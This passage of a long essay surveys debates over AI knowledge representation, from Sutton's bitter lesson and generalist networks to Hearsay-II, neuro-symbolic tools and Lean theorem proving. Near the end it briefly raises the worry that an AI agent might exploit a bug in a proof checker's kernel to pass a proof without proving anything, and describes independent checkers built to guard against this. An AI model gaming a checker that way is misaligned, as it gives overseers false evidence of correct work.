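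Sutton also chose his cases from history and did not test the lesson systematically. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) argues that most of the debate, including the work of Sutton's critics, has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, for example, argue that a network needs built-in assumptions to generalize reliably to unfamiliar situations and that scale alone does not supply them, but they don't test whether current systems have them. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites as better evidence a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage as the models grew, the opposite of what Sutton's pattern would predict.

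Recent results from language models are mixed. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a model with 104 billion weights needed a special hand-designed reward before it would structure its answers and check them, while a model with a trillion weights learned to do both without it. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, however, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found that built-in expert knowledge beat purely data-driven methods at writing programs for graphics chips. They argue that a system learns from finding out whether its answers were right, and that it can't get enough of these checks when each one takes a long time. If they are right, the lesson should hold best where checking is quick, as in board games.

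In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that the general methods "have just totally won". But he was unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson, since they take in so much human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also called the lesson an observation about one period of history that need not apply to the next 70 years.

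### Early attempts at a single network

Several teams at Google and DeepMind tried to build the general network directly. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained one network, the MultiModel, on eight tasks at once. It labelled photographs, captioned them, transcribed speech, parsed English sentences and translated in four language directions. Four small networks, for text, images, sound and categories, converted data into a common format and back. A large shared network did most of the computation, using convolution, attention and a "mixture of experts", a set of 240 small networks from which it picked four for each input. When Kaiser and colleagues removed attention, accuracy on English–French translation fell from 76% to 72%, but accuracy on photographs stayed at 67%, so a component designed for language at least did no harm on images. The MultiModel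 fell well short of the best specialized systems, which Kaiser and colleagues attributed partly to a lack of tuning.

In *Perceiver*, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) wanted to do without the separate input networks, but applying attention directly to raw input takes too much computation. Attention compares every element of the input with every other, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, needs about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer. The Perceiver has 512 vectors of its own, and only these attend to the pixels, which takes about 26 million comparisons. The 512 vectors then attend to one another in a deep stack of layers. The design worked with almost no change on images, sound, video and three-dimensional point clouds. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it scored 78.0%, level with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. But Jaegle and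 colleagues trained it afresh for each dataset, so the results support a common architecture but not common parameters.

The original Perceiver could produce only simple outputs such as a category. Its successor, *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), uses a separate query vector for each piece of output, such as a missing letter or the movement of one pixel. It processed English as raw bytes and still matched BERT, a transformer that works on pieces of words. On optical flow, which means estimating how far each pixel moves between two frames, it did better than the specialized network RAFT on scenes from an animated film but worse on real streets.

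Gato went furthest towards shared parameters. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, including video games, conversation, image captions and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They turned everything into one sequence, with a single vocabulary for words and movements. Pieces of words had numbers from 0 to 31,999, and the force in a robot's joint became one of 1,024 numbers starting at 32,000. Gato scored more than half as well as an expert on over 450 of the tasks. It had learned by imitating these experts, most of which were specialized programs.

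| Network | Test | Score | Specialized system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModel, 2017 | ImageNet, correct label among five guesses | 86% | 95% |
| | English–German translation (BLEU) | 21.2 | 26.0 |
| | English–French translation (BLEU) | 30.5 | 40.5 |
| Perceiver, 2021 | ImageNet, first guess | 78.0% | 86.5% |
| | Recognizing events from sound and video (mean average precision) | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| | Recognizing 3D shapes | 85.7% | 91.9% |
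| Perceiver IO, 2021 | English understanding (GLUE) | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| | Optical flow, animated film (error, lower is better) | 2.42 | 2.57 |
| | Optical flow, real streets (error, lower is better) | 4.98 | 4.23 |
| Gato, 2022 | Atari games at human level or better | 23 | 44 |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones.)

The Atari comparison is the most informative, because the specialized system had the same design and size as Gato and differed only in being trained on Atari alone. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better, since they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. They also found that some of what Gato had learned carried over to new tasks. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But on the game Boxing, which they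 had left out of the pretraining, a network trained from scratch did better than any of the pretrained ones.

General models have since replaced all of these networks. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of multimodal understanding, compares more than twenty models that take in text and pictures, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several sizes of Qwen3-VL. *Game-TARS* (2025) criticizes Gato for encoding actions differently in each domain. Newer agents such as SIMA and Game-TARS take screen pixels as input and control a keyboard and mouse, as a person would, so the same format works for any game.

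### What counts as similar

A network applies what it has learned about one thing to another according to how similar their vectors are, so whatever determines similarity also determines the network's conclusions. A critic can fairly object that a supposedly neutral architecture hides the choice of what counts as similar, while a logical rule makes it explicit.

Hinton and colleagues give an example in which the obvious representation, with one unit for each letter in each position, fails. In a tiny language, "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. "Weg" shares two letters with each of the real words, which share only the g with each other. No set of connections from these units to a single output unit can separate words from non-words. Units that respond to the pairs "wi" and "le" solve the problem.

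Connectionists answer that a network can learn such units itself. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network with no layers between input and output must use the code the outside world provides, while intermediate layers let it build a different code. In the family-tree example, all pairs of people began equally similar, so the later similarities came from the facts the network learned.

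I find this answer mostly convincing.

Many different internal patterns will fit the same training examples, so something has to favour one that also works on new cases. Sutton told Patel that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used with backpropagation, only finds a solution to the problems in the training data. When networks generalize well, in his view, it is because researchers kept trying designs until they found one that did.

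Jaegle and colleagues measured how much one such assumption matters. They attached a position code to every pixel of the ImageNet pictures, then shuffled the pixels in the same way for every picture. The accuracy of ResNet-50, whose filters look at neighbouring pixels, fell from 73.5% to 39.4%. The Perceiver's accuracy stayed at 78.0% because it treats its input as an unordered set. But its position codes still described a two-dimensional grid. A version that learned the codes from scratch reached 70.9%, though it was also a simpler network, because the full one trained unstably without the grid.

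Jaegle and colleagues defend the position codes by arguing that a network can learn to use or ignore them, and that adapting them to a new data type takes much less work than redesigning an architecture. They also acknowledge using training tricks specific to each data type. Cropping photographs at random, for example, teaches the network to recognize a cup when only part of it is visible. Their design makes the assumptions weaker and easier to change, but it can't remove them all, because a learner with no assumptions would have no reason to prefer one guess about a new case to another.

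### Whether people can read vectors

Anyone who knows the notation can read Glaze(c17, lead), check it against the cup and delete it if it is wrong, but nobody can do that with the 412th entry of a learned vector. This difference matters most when a person is accountable for a decision, as a doctor is when ordering a blood test on a network's advice.

Hinton and colleagues replied in 1986 that people find it easier to believe they understand a network when they wire it up by hand, with one unit per concept. But if the network's behaviour comes from many interacting influences, they wrote, this understanding "can often be illusory". The same is true of large symbolic systems. Anyone trained in CycL can read any one of Cyc's millions of rules, but nobody can read them all and foresee what they jointly imply. Sutton goes further and calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex".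 If he is right, any account simple enough to read would leave most of them out.

Hinton's work on the family trees offers a more practical method, which is to list the people for whom a unit is active instead of asking what the unit means. A unit that is active for all the English people and none of the Italians is easy enough to interpret. Researchers now do this on a large scale. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained a second network to split the vectors inside one of its Claude models into millions of features, and people could recognize what many of the features responded to.

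Correcting a network is harder than reading it. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to their meanings, with 99.9% accuracy. When they removed one of the 20 units in its middle layer, the network usually became slightly worse at several words without losing any one completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, it made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of a different word. A network that degrades this way is robust to damage, but nobody can delete a single false fact from it by removing one unit, as they could by deleting a row from a database.

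## The case for keeping several representations

A false fact is easy to delete from a database but hard to remove from a neural network. A network can easily recognize that a mug is similar to a cup, which is hard to do with a database. Pluralists conclude that a machine should have both, and probably several other representations, and use whichever suits the problem.

### Minsky's argument

Marvin Minsky had helped turn people against neural networks in 1969, but he did not favor logic alone either. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he recalls that students in the 1960s and 1970s often asked him which kind of representation was best, and that he used to reply that the field needed more research. By 1990 his answer was that really hard problems require several representations, because each kind of data structure is good for some purposes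 and bad for others. A program with only one scheme also has nothing to fall back on when that scheme fails.

One of his examples comes from logic itself. Take four statements A, B, C and D, and write AB for "A and B":

A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D

AB ∨ AC ∨ AD ∨ BC ∨ BD ∨ CD

ABC ∨ ABD ∨ ACD ∨ BCD

These formulas mean that at least one, at least two and at least three of the four statements are true, respectively. A program that compares them term by term will find almost nothing in common, but writing them as S(1), S(2) and S(3) makes their similarity obvious.

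Minsky's best-known example is the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book". He thinks that hearing it sets off many kinds of mental activity, most of them unconscious:

- a picture of the scene
- a sense of the posture and touch involved
- a script for how giving usually goes
- the roles of the two people
- their social motives
- default assumptions about Mary, Jack and the book
- expectations about what happened before and what will happen next

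Each representation helps answer different questions. We can tell from the script that Jack now has the book, and the motives help to explain why Mary parted with it. (Psychologists disagree about whether people store anything like a picture.) Something has to coordinate the representations, so that the Jack in the picture is also the Jack in the script. Minsky proposed mechanisms called polynemes, which would activate the corresponding part of each representation. Other parts of the mind would act as managers, switching to a different representation when reasoning with one got stuck.

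He thought that both camps had missed this because they wanted to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible. He wanted them to copy biology instead, since a brain consists of thousands of specialized systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. (Some current multimodal models likewise reserve separate weights for separate data types.)

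The appeal to biology is suggestive but weak. Evolution can't redesign a brain from scratch, so some of the brain's variety may be an accident that an engineer could avoid. Polynemes were also a conjecture, not a working program. Minsky is more persuasive about purposes. Two armchairs of the same shape, one much heavier than the other, are alike for sitting in but not for carrying upstairs. No single measure of similarity is right for both tasks. A supporter of learned vectors can reply that a network may emphasize different entries of the same vector for different tasks. That would meet the objection within one formalism if the vector includes the chair's weight.

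### Maps and sentences

The philosopher Aaron Sloman had already worked out more exactly what different representations are good for in *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* (1971). He contrasts analogical representations, such as maps, with "Fregean" ones, such as formulas. In an analogical representation, parts stand for parts of the thing represented, and relations between the parts stand for relations within the thing. The representation therefore resembles the thing in structure, though the match can be complicated. In a photograph of a floor, for instance, "higher up" means "further away".

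Fregean representations take their name from the logician Gottlob Frege, who analysed expressions as functions applied to arguments. For example, "the brother of the wife of Tom" becomes brother(wife(Tom)). The structure of this expression matches the procedure for finding the man, not the structure of the man himself. Logic is purely Fregean, and English is mostly Fregean.

Sloman argued that a diagram can be part of a proof, whereas many philosophers held that it can only help someone find one. By his definition, an inference is valid if the structure of the representations and the rules for interpreting them guarantee that the conclusion fits every situation that the premises fit. Pictures can meet this condition as well as sentences can. For example, if the circle for the men in a room lies inside the circle for students, and the circle for redheads lies entirely outside the circle for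 students, then the circles for men and redheads cannot overlap, so none of the men has red hair.

Some changes are also easier to make on a map. If one town is in the wrong place, we have to correct 99 of the 4,950 entries in a list of the distances between 100 towns, but on a map we only have to move one dot. Impossible things, such as "the largest prime number", are easy to describe but harder to draw, so a program that searches through drawings should waste less time on them. Sloman therefore objected to McCarthy and Hayes's plan for a robot that would use a formal language to infer that its strategy would work. A robot that has to lay a plank across a ditch could instead turn and shift a line on an internal map until the line spans the gap.

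Sloman granted that Fregean languages are far more general. It is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to devise one kind of two-dimensional picture that can represent political, mechanical, musical and chemical structures. But because Fregean languages are so general, a program that uses them needs elaborate extra methods to solve any particular kind of problem efficiently.

Sloman took back part of the argument in *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975). Fregean representations can provide all the benefits of analogical ones if a programmer organizes them well. For example, a program that stores "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Cy", with pointers between statements that mention the same person, can use these statements just like a list of people in order of height. Sloman also pointed out that imitating a situation is sometimes a poor way to reason about it. If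 you start in room A and move back and forth between A and B, a simulation takes 377 steps to find where you are after 377 moves. But 377 is odd, and an odd number of moves always ends in B.

Sloman still thought that programs need analogical representations, even if programmers build them out of Fregean ones. A decade later, in *Why we need many knowledge representation formalisms* (1985), he was still defending the use of varied formalisms. Reichgelt and van Harmelen, in *Criteria for Choosing Representation Languages and Control Regimes for Expert Systems*, reached a similar view from engineering practice and called for guidelines for matching the formalism to the task and the domain.

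### The pulley problem

If a well-organized set of sentences can serve the same purpose as a map, representations should be compared by how easily a program can find the information it needs. Larkin and Simon measured this by putting one problem into two informationally equivalent forms, a list of sentences and a diagram, and asking whether the two were also computationally equivalent, meaning equally easy to draw conclusions from.

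Their example has two weights and three pulleys. A rope runs over pulley A, with the first weight on its left end and the second on its right. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which goes up over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Pulley C holds up a short rope, which helps support the second weight. Nothing moves, the ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, and there is no friction. How heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

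The letters p and q stand for the two sides of the first rope, x, y and z for the three stretches of the second, and s for the short rope. If the first weight is 1, the solution takes seven steps. The last column gives the number of items a program has to look at when the problem is a list of sentences.

| Step | Inference | Items searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first weight hangs from p alone, so p carries 1 | 25 |
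| 2 | p and q pass over the same pulley, so q carries 1 | 7 |
| 3 | Pulley A hangs from x, so x carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 4 | x and y pass over the same pulley, so y carries 2 | 19 |
| 5 | y and z pass under the same pulley, so z carries 2 | 14 |
| 6 | Pulley C, held up by y and z, supports s, so s carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
| 7 | The second weight hangs from q and s alone, so it is 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |

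After checking 138 items in all, the program finds that the second weight is five times as heavy as the first. In the first step, it has to check all 25 items in the list to make sure that the first weight hangs from no other rope. By the last step it has added six results to the list, and it has to check all 31 items for the same reason. In the steps between, it repeatedly searches the list to find which rope goes over which pulley.

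In the diagram version, Larkin and Simon gave each object a location and recorded every fact under the locations it concerns. When the program is at a location, it can immediately use everything recorded there, then move to one of at most two neighbouring locations. At a few points it may try a rule too early, but the attempt fails at once because a value is missing. The program makes the same seven inferences with almost no searching. It also no longer needs names such as "the second weight" to connect facts about the same object.

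The comparison is a little unfair to sentences. Larkin and Simon compared an indexed diagram with an unindexed list, and they acknowledge that a programmer could avoid much of the searching by adding an index from each object to the facts about it. But the right index depends on the questions people will ask, and a diagram already has one that suits questions about neighbouring things.

A second advantage of diagrams is that they show things the text only implies. In Larkin and Simon's other example, a geometry problem mentions only two parallel lines and a line that crosses them. Someone who draws the lines can see the eight angles they form, while a program working from the sentences has to infer that the angles exist before it can use them. Drawing takes work too, and it helps only people who know what to look for. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams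 may lack the rules for making inferences from them.

### A theorem that all universal formalisms are the same

In *A Theory of Formalisms for Representing Knowledge*, Zhang, Jiang and Quan (2025) proved a theorem that seems to make the choice of formalism unimportant. They judge a system only by its answers. The system receives a database D of observed facts and a question φ, and either infers φ or does not. For example, D might contain DrinksFrom(ann, c17) and LeadGlazed(c17), and φ might be TakesInLead(ann).

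A *knowledge base*, in their sense, is the set of all pairs (D, φ) for which the answer is yes. It has to meet five conditions:

1. Logical truths follow from every database.
2. Whatever follows logically from an answer is also an answer.
3. If φ and ψ are both answers, so is "φ and ψ".
4. New observations never remove an answer. (This does not apply to matters on which the database is complete by definition.)
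5. Renaming the objects makes no difference.

A *formalism* Γ assigns a knowledge base Γ(π) to every legal expression π, such as a logical theory or a program. There must be a program that can tell which expressions are legal, and another that eventually confirms every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

Γ *reduces* to another formalism Γ′ if a program p can translate every expression without changing any answers:

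Γ(π) = Γ′(p(π)) for every π

A formalism is *universal* if every formalism reduces to it. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that any two universal formalisms are *recursively isomorphic*, meaning that some program translates between them by pairing every expression in each with exactly one in the other.

The proof follows Hartley Rogers' isomorphism theorem of 1958, which established the same result for Gödel numberings, the standard ways of numbering all computer programs. Zhang and colleagues first construct a universal formalism, Θ, to compare the others with. They convert every program M into a program M* that adds whatever answers the five conditions require, and Θ consists of these converted programs. They convert every program because Rice's theorem implies that no program can pick out the ones whose answers already form a knowledge base. An expression π from any other formalism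 translates into Θ as that formalism's own reasoning program with π built in.

Every universal formalism therefore translates into Θ, and Θ translates back. But several expressions might share one translation. In one direction, padding prevents this, because every program has infinitely many variants that give the same answers and the translator can always pick an unused one. In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues use a version of the recursion theorem, which guarantees that however a program rewrites the expressions of Θ, at least one of them still gives the same answers. Once both translations are one-to-one, a program can go back and forth between the two formalisms and pair off their expressions with none left over.

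Another theorem covers pairs of weaker formalisms, as long as each can be translated into the other and both allow padding. First-order logic allows padding because φ can be lengthened to "φ and φ" without changing its meaning.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that for any operation on one representation, such as gradient descent on a network's weights, there is a matching operation on the other. Progress on either should therefore help both. They expect that either all of these approaches will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or none will.

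The theorem is good support for common expression, the claim that one formalism can express any content. It doesn't support much more, because it allows an offline translation of any cost. Suppose that p translates networks into logical theories and g is one step of gradient descent. The matching operation on a theory π is then

p(g(p⁻¹(π)))

This procedure translates the theory into a network, trains the network for one step and translates it back. The mathematics is correct, but it gives a logician no practical way to learn from data, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small change to the weights corresponds to a small or sensible change to the theory.

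Zhang and colleagues also leave out learning, which they say can generally happen offline, and error rates, which they consider extremely difficult to define for reasoning. In practice, symbolic systems and networks differ most in these two respects. Trained networks may not count as knowledge bases in this sense, since a network can accept both φ and ψ but reject "φ and ψ".

The pulley problem still supports keeping several representations. Larkin and Simon's two representations could be translated into each other, yet one needed 138 searches and the other almost none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning is similarly efficient in equally expressive formalisms, but a translation that preserves every answer need not preserve the time it takes to reach one. Translation into Θ is fast only because it carries the original reasoning program along. A translated diagram is still a diagram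 with its own program for reading it, inside a larger system, which is essentially what pluralists want.

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) warns that a more extreme version of the problem arises if any mapping may connect a network to a logic. The same network then encodes every knowledge base in every logic, so it is meaningless to claim that it encodes one of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring translations to be computable and to preserve all answers, but a useful translation has to meet stricter conditions.

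Current language models also can have information without being able to use it. In *TREAT* (2026), models that could recognize a theorem in its standard form often failed to recognize it in a mathematically equivalent one. They had very probably learned the theorem, so the unfamiliar form seems to have kept them from retrieving it.

### Hearsay-II and Harpy

A translation that takes a lot of work may still be worthwhile if the system does it once and then answers thousands of questions. In a speech-understanding contest in the 1970s, this approach beat keeping several representations.

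In 1971 a study group set the goals for a five-year, DARPA-funded programme. By 1976 a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar. It should get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Carnegie Mellon University entered two systems with nearly opposite designs.

Hearsay-II kept several representations of the same speech. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a shared database, called the blackboard, with separate levels for segments of sound, syllables, words and phrases. Independent programs monitored the blackboard and added or revised guesses, each with a credibility rating. One program might propose both "till" and "tell" for the same stretch of sound, and another might later favour "tell" because it fitted the grammar. A scheduler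 gave computing time to the most promising guesses first. This mattered because the first pass found only about 75% of the words spoken. In one experiment, the scheduler reduced the error rate from 48% to 29% and more than halved the processing time.

Harpy put nearly everything into one network. Its builders wrote a grammar, a graph of possible pronunciations for each word, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. A compiler spent 13 hours combining these into a network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted utterance. To recognize a sentence, Harpy moved through the network one sound segment at a time and kept only the paths that scored close to the best so far. It typically matched about 3% of the nodes.

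Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results, including those of HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and of a system from the System Development Corporation (SDC):

| System | Sentences | Speakers | Average number of possible next words | Errors in meaning | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
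| HWIM | 124 | 3 men | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 man | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and the SDC system were tested on much harder grammars, so only the first two rows make a fair comparison. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, call it and Harpy directly comparable and accept that Harpy was both more accurate and faster. But 9% of 22 sentences is two sentences, which is too few to measure a gap of four percentage points. Raj Reddy reports a larger test in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. On about 100 sentences with Harpy's grammar, Hearsay-II got 16% wrong, even though the sentences came from its training data, and ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. Reddy worked on both systems, so he had no obvious reason to favour one.

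Erman and colleagues offer three explanations. Harpy's compiled network was efficient enough to keep unlikely paths open for longer, so it rarely discarded the right one. Hearsay-II had weaker rules for the sounds between words, which they call an accident of its history. Harpy's builders also had more time for testing and tuning, partly because each run took little computation and partly because Hearsay-II had a major reorganization late in the project. Only the first explanation, and part of the third, counts against using several representations.

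Harpy doesn't fit very well with Sutton's account of the contest as a victory of statistics over human knowledge, because its network was full of handwritten knowledge about words and sounds. *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, explains that Harpy even dropped the transition probabilities used in Dragon, an earlier statistical system at Carnegie Mellon. Harpy had a single representation when it ran, but people had written its knowledge in several notations.

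The blackboard only partly unified Hearsay-II. Most of the system's programs kept private data structures for their own work, such as a large table of which words can follow which. Its builders tried to move this work onto the blackboard, but the attempts either failed or made the system intolerably slow. The common format worked for messages between the programs but not for the reasoning inside them, and Cyc's engineers found much the same with CycL.

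Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's design to struggle when a task needed more complex kinds of knowledge. Reddy also thought it would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, though he did not consider this limit insurmountable. Speech recognition nevertheless followed Harpy's approach. For about three decades the leading systems searched large probabilistic networks of sounds and words, and their vocabularies grew well past 10,000 words. Researchers used the blackboard more for problems where nobody could list the possible answers in advance, such as planning and working out the structure of proteins from X-ray data.

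## The case for joining neural networks to formal languages

In Hearsay-II, one program proposed a word and another checked whether it fitted the grammar. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network similarly proposes something, and a program built around a formal language, such as a logic or a programming language, stores, executes or checks it.

The case for joining neural networks to formal languages is strongest for long chains of reasoning. If a network gets each step right 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that a chain of n steps contains no error is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 99% for 100 steps but only 0.05% for 76,000. These figures are too low because a network can catch some of its own mistakes, though it can also miss the same mistake twice. If a checker tests every step by fixed rules, the network can redo the steps that fail.

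### Marcus against LeCun and Browning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for hybrids for much of his career. In a 2022 essay in Noema, he replied to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jacob Browning, a philosopher in LeCun's laboratory. Marcus disagreed with them about where symbol manipulation comes from. Symbol manipulation means applying rules to expressions according to their form, as in algebra. For example, anyone who knows that x + x = 2x can apply it to a number they have never seen.

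Marcus argues that either symbol manipulation is innate, or something else is innate that makes it possible to acquire. (In a machine, "innate" means that the designers built it in.) In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he reports that three-layer networks failed to learn several aspects of symbol manipulation. He also cites experiments from his own laboratory in which seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". They could then tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although the syllables in both were new to them. Marcus adds that built-in structure makes learning more efficient, citing LeCun's own best-known work, the convolutional network.

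LeCun and Browning, as Marcus quotes them, agree that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation but think that a system can learn it. They point to maps, rituals and social roles, which people learn over a long adolescence. They also note that deep learning has overcome many obstacles that critics thought it could not, and warn against mistaking "hurdles for walls". Marcus replied that this ignores the evidence from infants, and that past success is weak evidence that deep learning will solve the next problem.

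The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Marcus says nobody ever denied that symbol manipulation might be learnable, and that a system that had learned it would still be a hybrid. His either-or claim is hard to refute, because every network has some built-in design that could count as the "something else". His claim that the deep learning systems of 2022 could not reliably learn symbol manipulation through training is easier to refute. One of his examples was Minerva, a Google model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

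On that claim, LeCun and Browning's prediction has held up well. Scott Alexander had already made a similar case in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointing out that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus answered that the later models were right more often but still had the same underlying problem. Since then, transformers have learned to write long programs and formal proofs, mostly from examples and practice.

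### Tools, formal languages and rules in training

Whether symbols are learned or built in, engineers most often connect them to a network by letting the network call a symbolic tool. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for 4,817 × 3,926. The model writes a line of Python, `print(4817 * 3926)`, instead of predicting the digits of the answer one by one, which is the kind of task Minerva failed at. A separate program runs the line and adds the result, 18911542, to the model's sequence as tokens, and the model uses it in its reply. Chatbots analyse spreadsheets and draw graphs in the same way, and they can also write database queries.

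In July 2025 Scientific American reported that xAI's model Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 hard academic questions, and 38.6% when it could use tools. The tools included web search as well as code execution, so code accounts for only part of the gain. Running code also guarantees less than checking a proof does, because if the model has misread the question, Python will compute an exact answer to a different question.

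In some systems, a symbolic program calls the network. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), describes the core of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code as largely one big if-then statement with 486 branch points, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling. This conclusion is premature, because almost any software product that contains a network would count as neuro-symbolic by this standard, and separating the two causes would require testing a weaker and a stronger network inside the same loop.

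A network can also write its whole answer in a formal language. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Together with a system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to a timeline on the Lean website, a more recent system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a contest for university students.

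The remaining approach is to build rules into training. For example, one rule might be that every cup is a container. If a network gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cup and a 20% chance of showing a container, and we treat these as independent, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Engineers can add a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.72) ≈ 1.27 to the network's error, and backpropagation will then adjust the weights to make violations less likely. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used penalties of this kind for impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms. But a penalty only discourages violations, so DeepMind ran a conventional physics program on the finished predictions to remove the remaining ones.

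Hybrids can also be cheap to run. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test reasoning with coloured grids, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a hybrid by Timothy Duggan and colleagues used almost 100 times less energy than its neural rival. He also says the hybrid was purpose-built and the approach is "not a panacea".

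### How a model proves a theorem in Lean

Leonardo de Moura introduced the Lean theorem prover in 2013. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, which any new proof can use.

Suppose that a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It receives the statement, which it may not change, and writes a proof below it:

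```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb]⟩
```

The first two lines contain the statement, where m and n are natural numbers and hm and hn are the assumptions that they are even. In Mathlib, "m is even" means that m = a + a for some number a. The next two lines take such a number a for m and b for n, and name the two equations ha and hb. The last line uses a + b as the number that gives m + n when added to itself, and tries to prove this by replacing m and n with a + a and b + b.

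Lean rejects the last line with an error message that ends:

```
unsolved goals
⊢ a + a + (b + b) = a + b + (a + b)
```

The two sides are obviously equal, but the proof has not justified changing the order of the terms. The model reads the message as ordinary text and changes the line to

```
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

where `omega` calls a procedure for this kind of arithmetic. Lean now accepts the proof.

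The proof is the same whether the model knew about `omega` or tried fifty other things first. No one has to trust `omega` either, because it produces a detailed proof that a small central program, the kernel, checks. The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models helped people find several in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers on the same proof, and Breitner wrote a new one, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

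A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. His line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Attempts to prove it will fail, which at least reveals the mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because the checker would accept the proof.

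In current research too, people still have to check that formal code states the intended result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked the hardest of them.

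### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about stacking spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formalize their own papers.

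On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an explanatory paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof.

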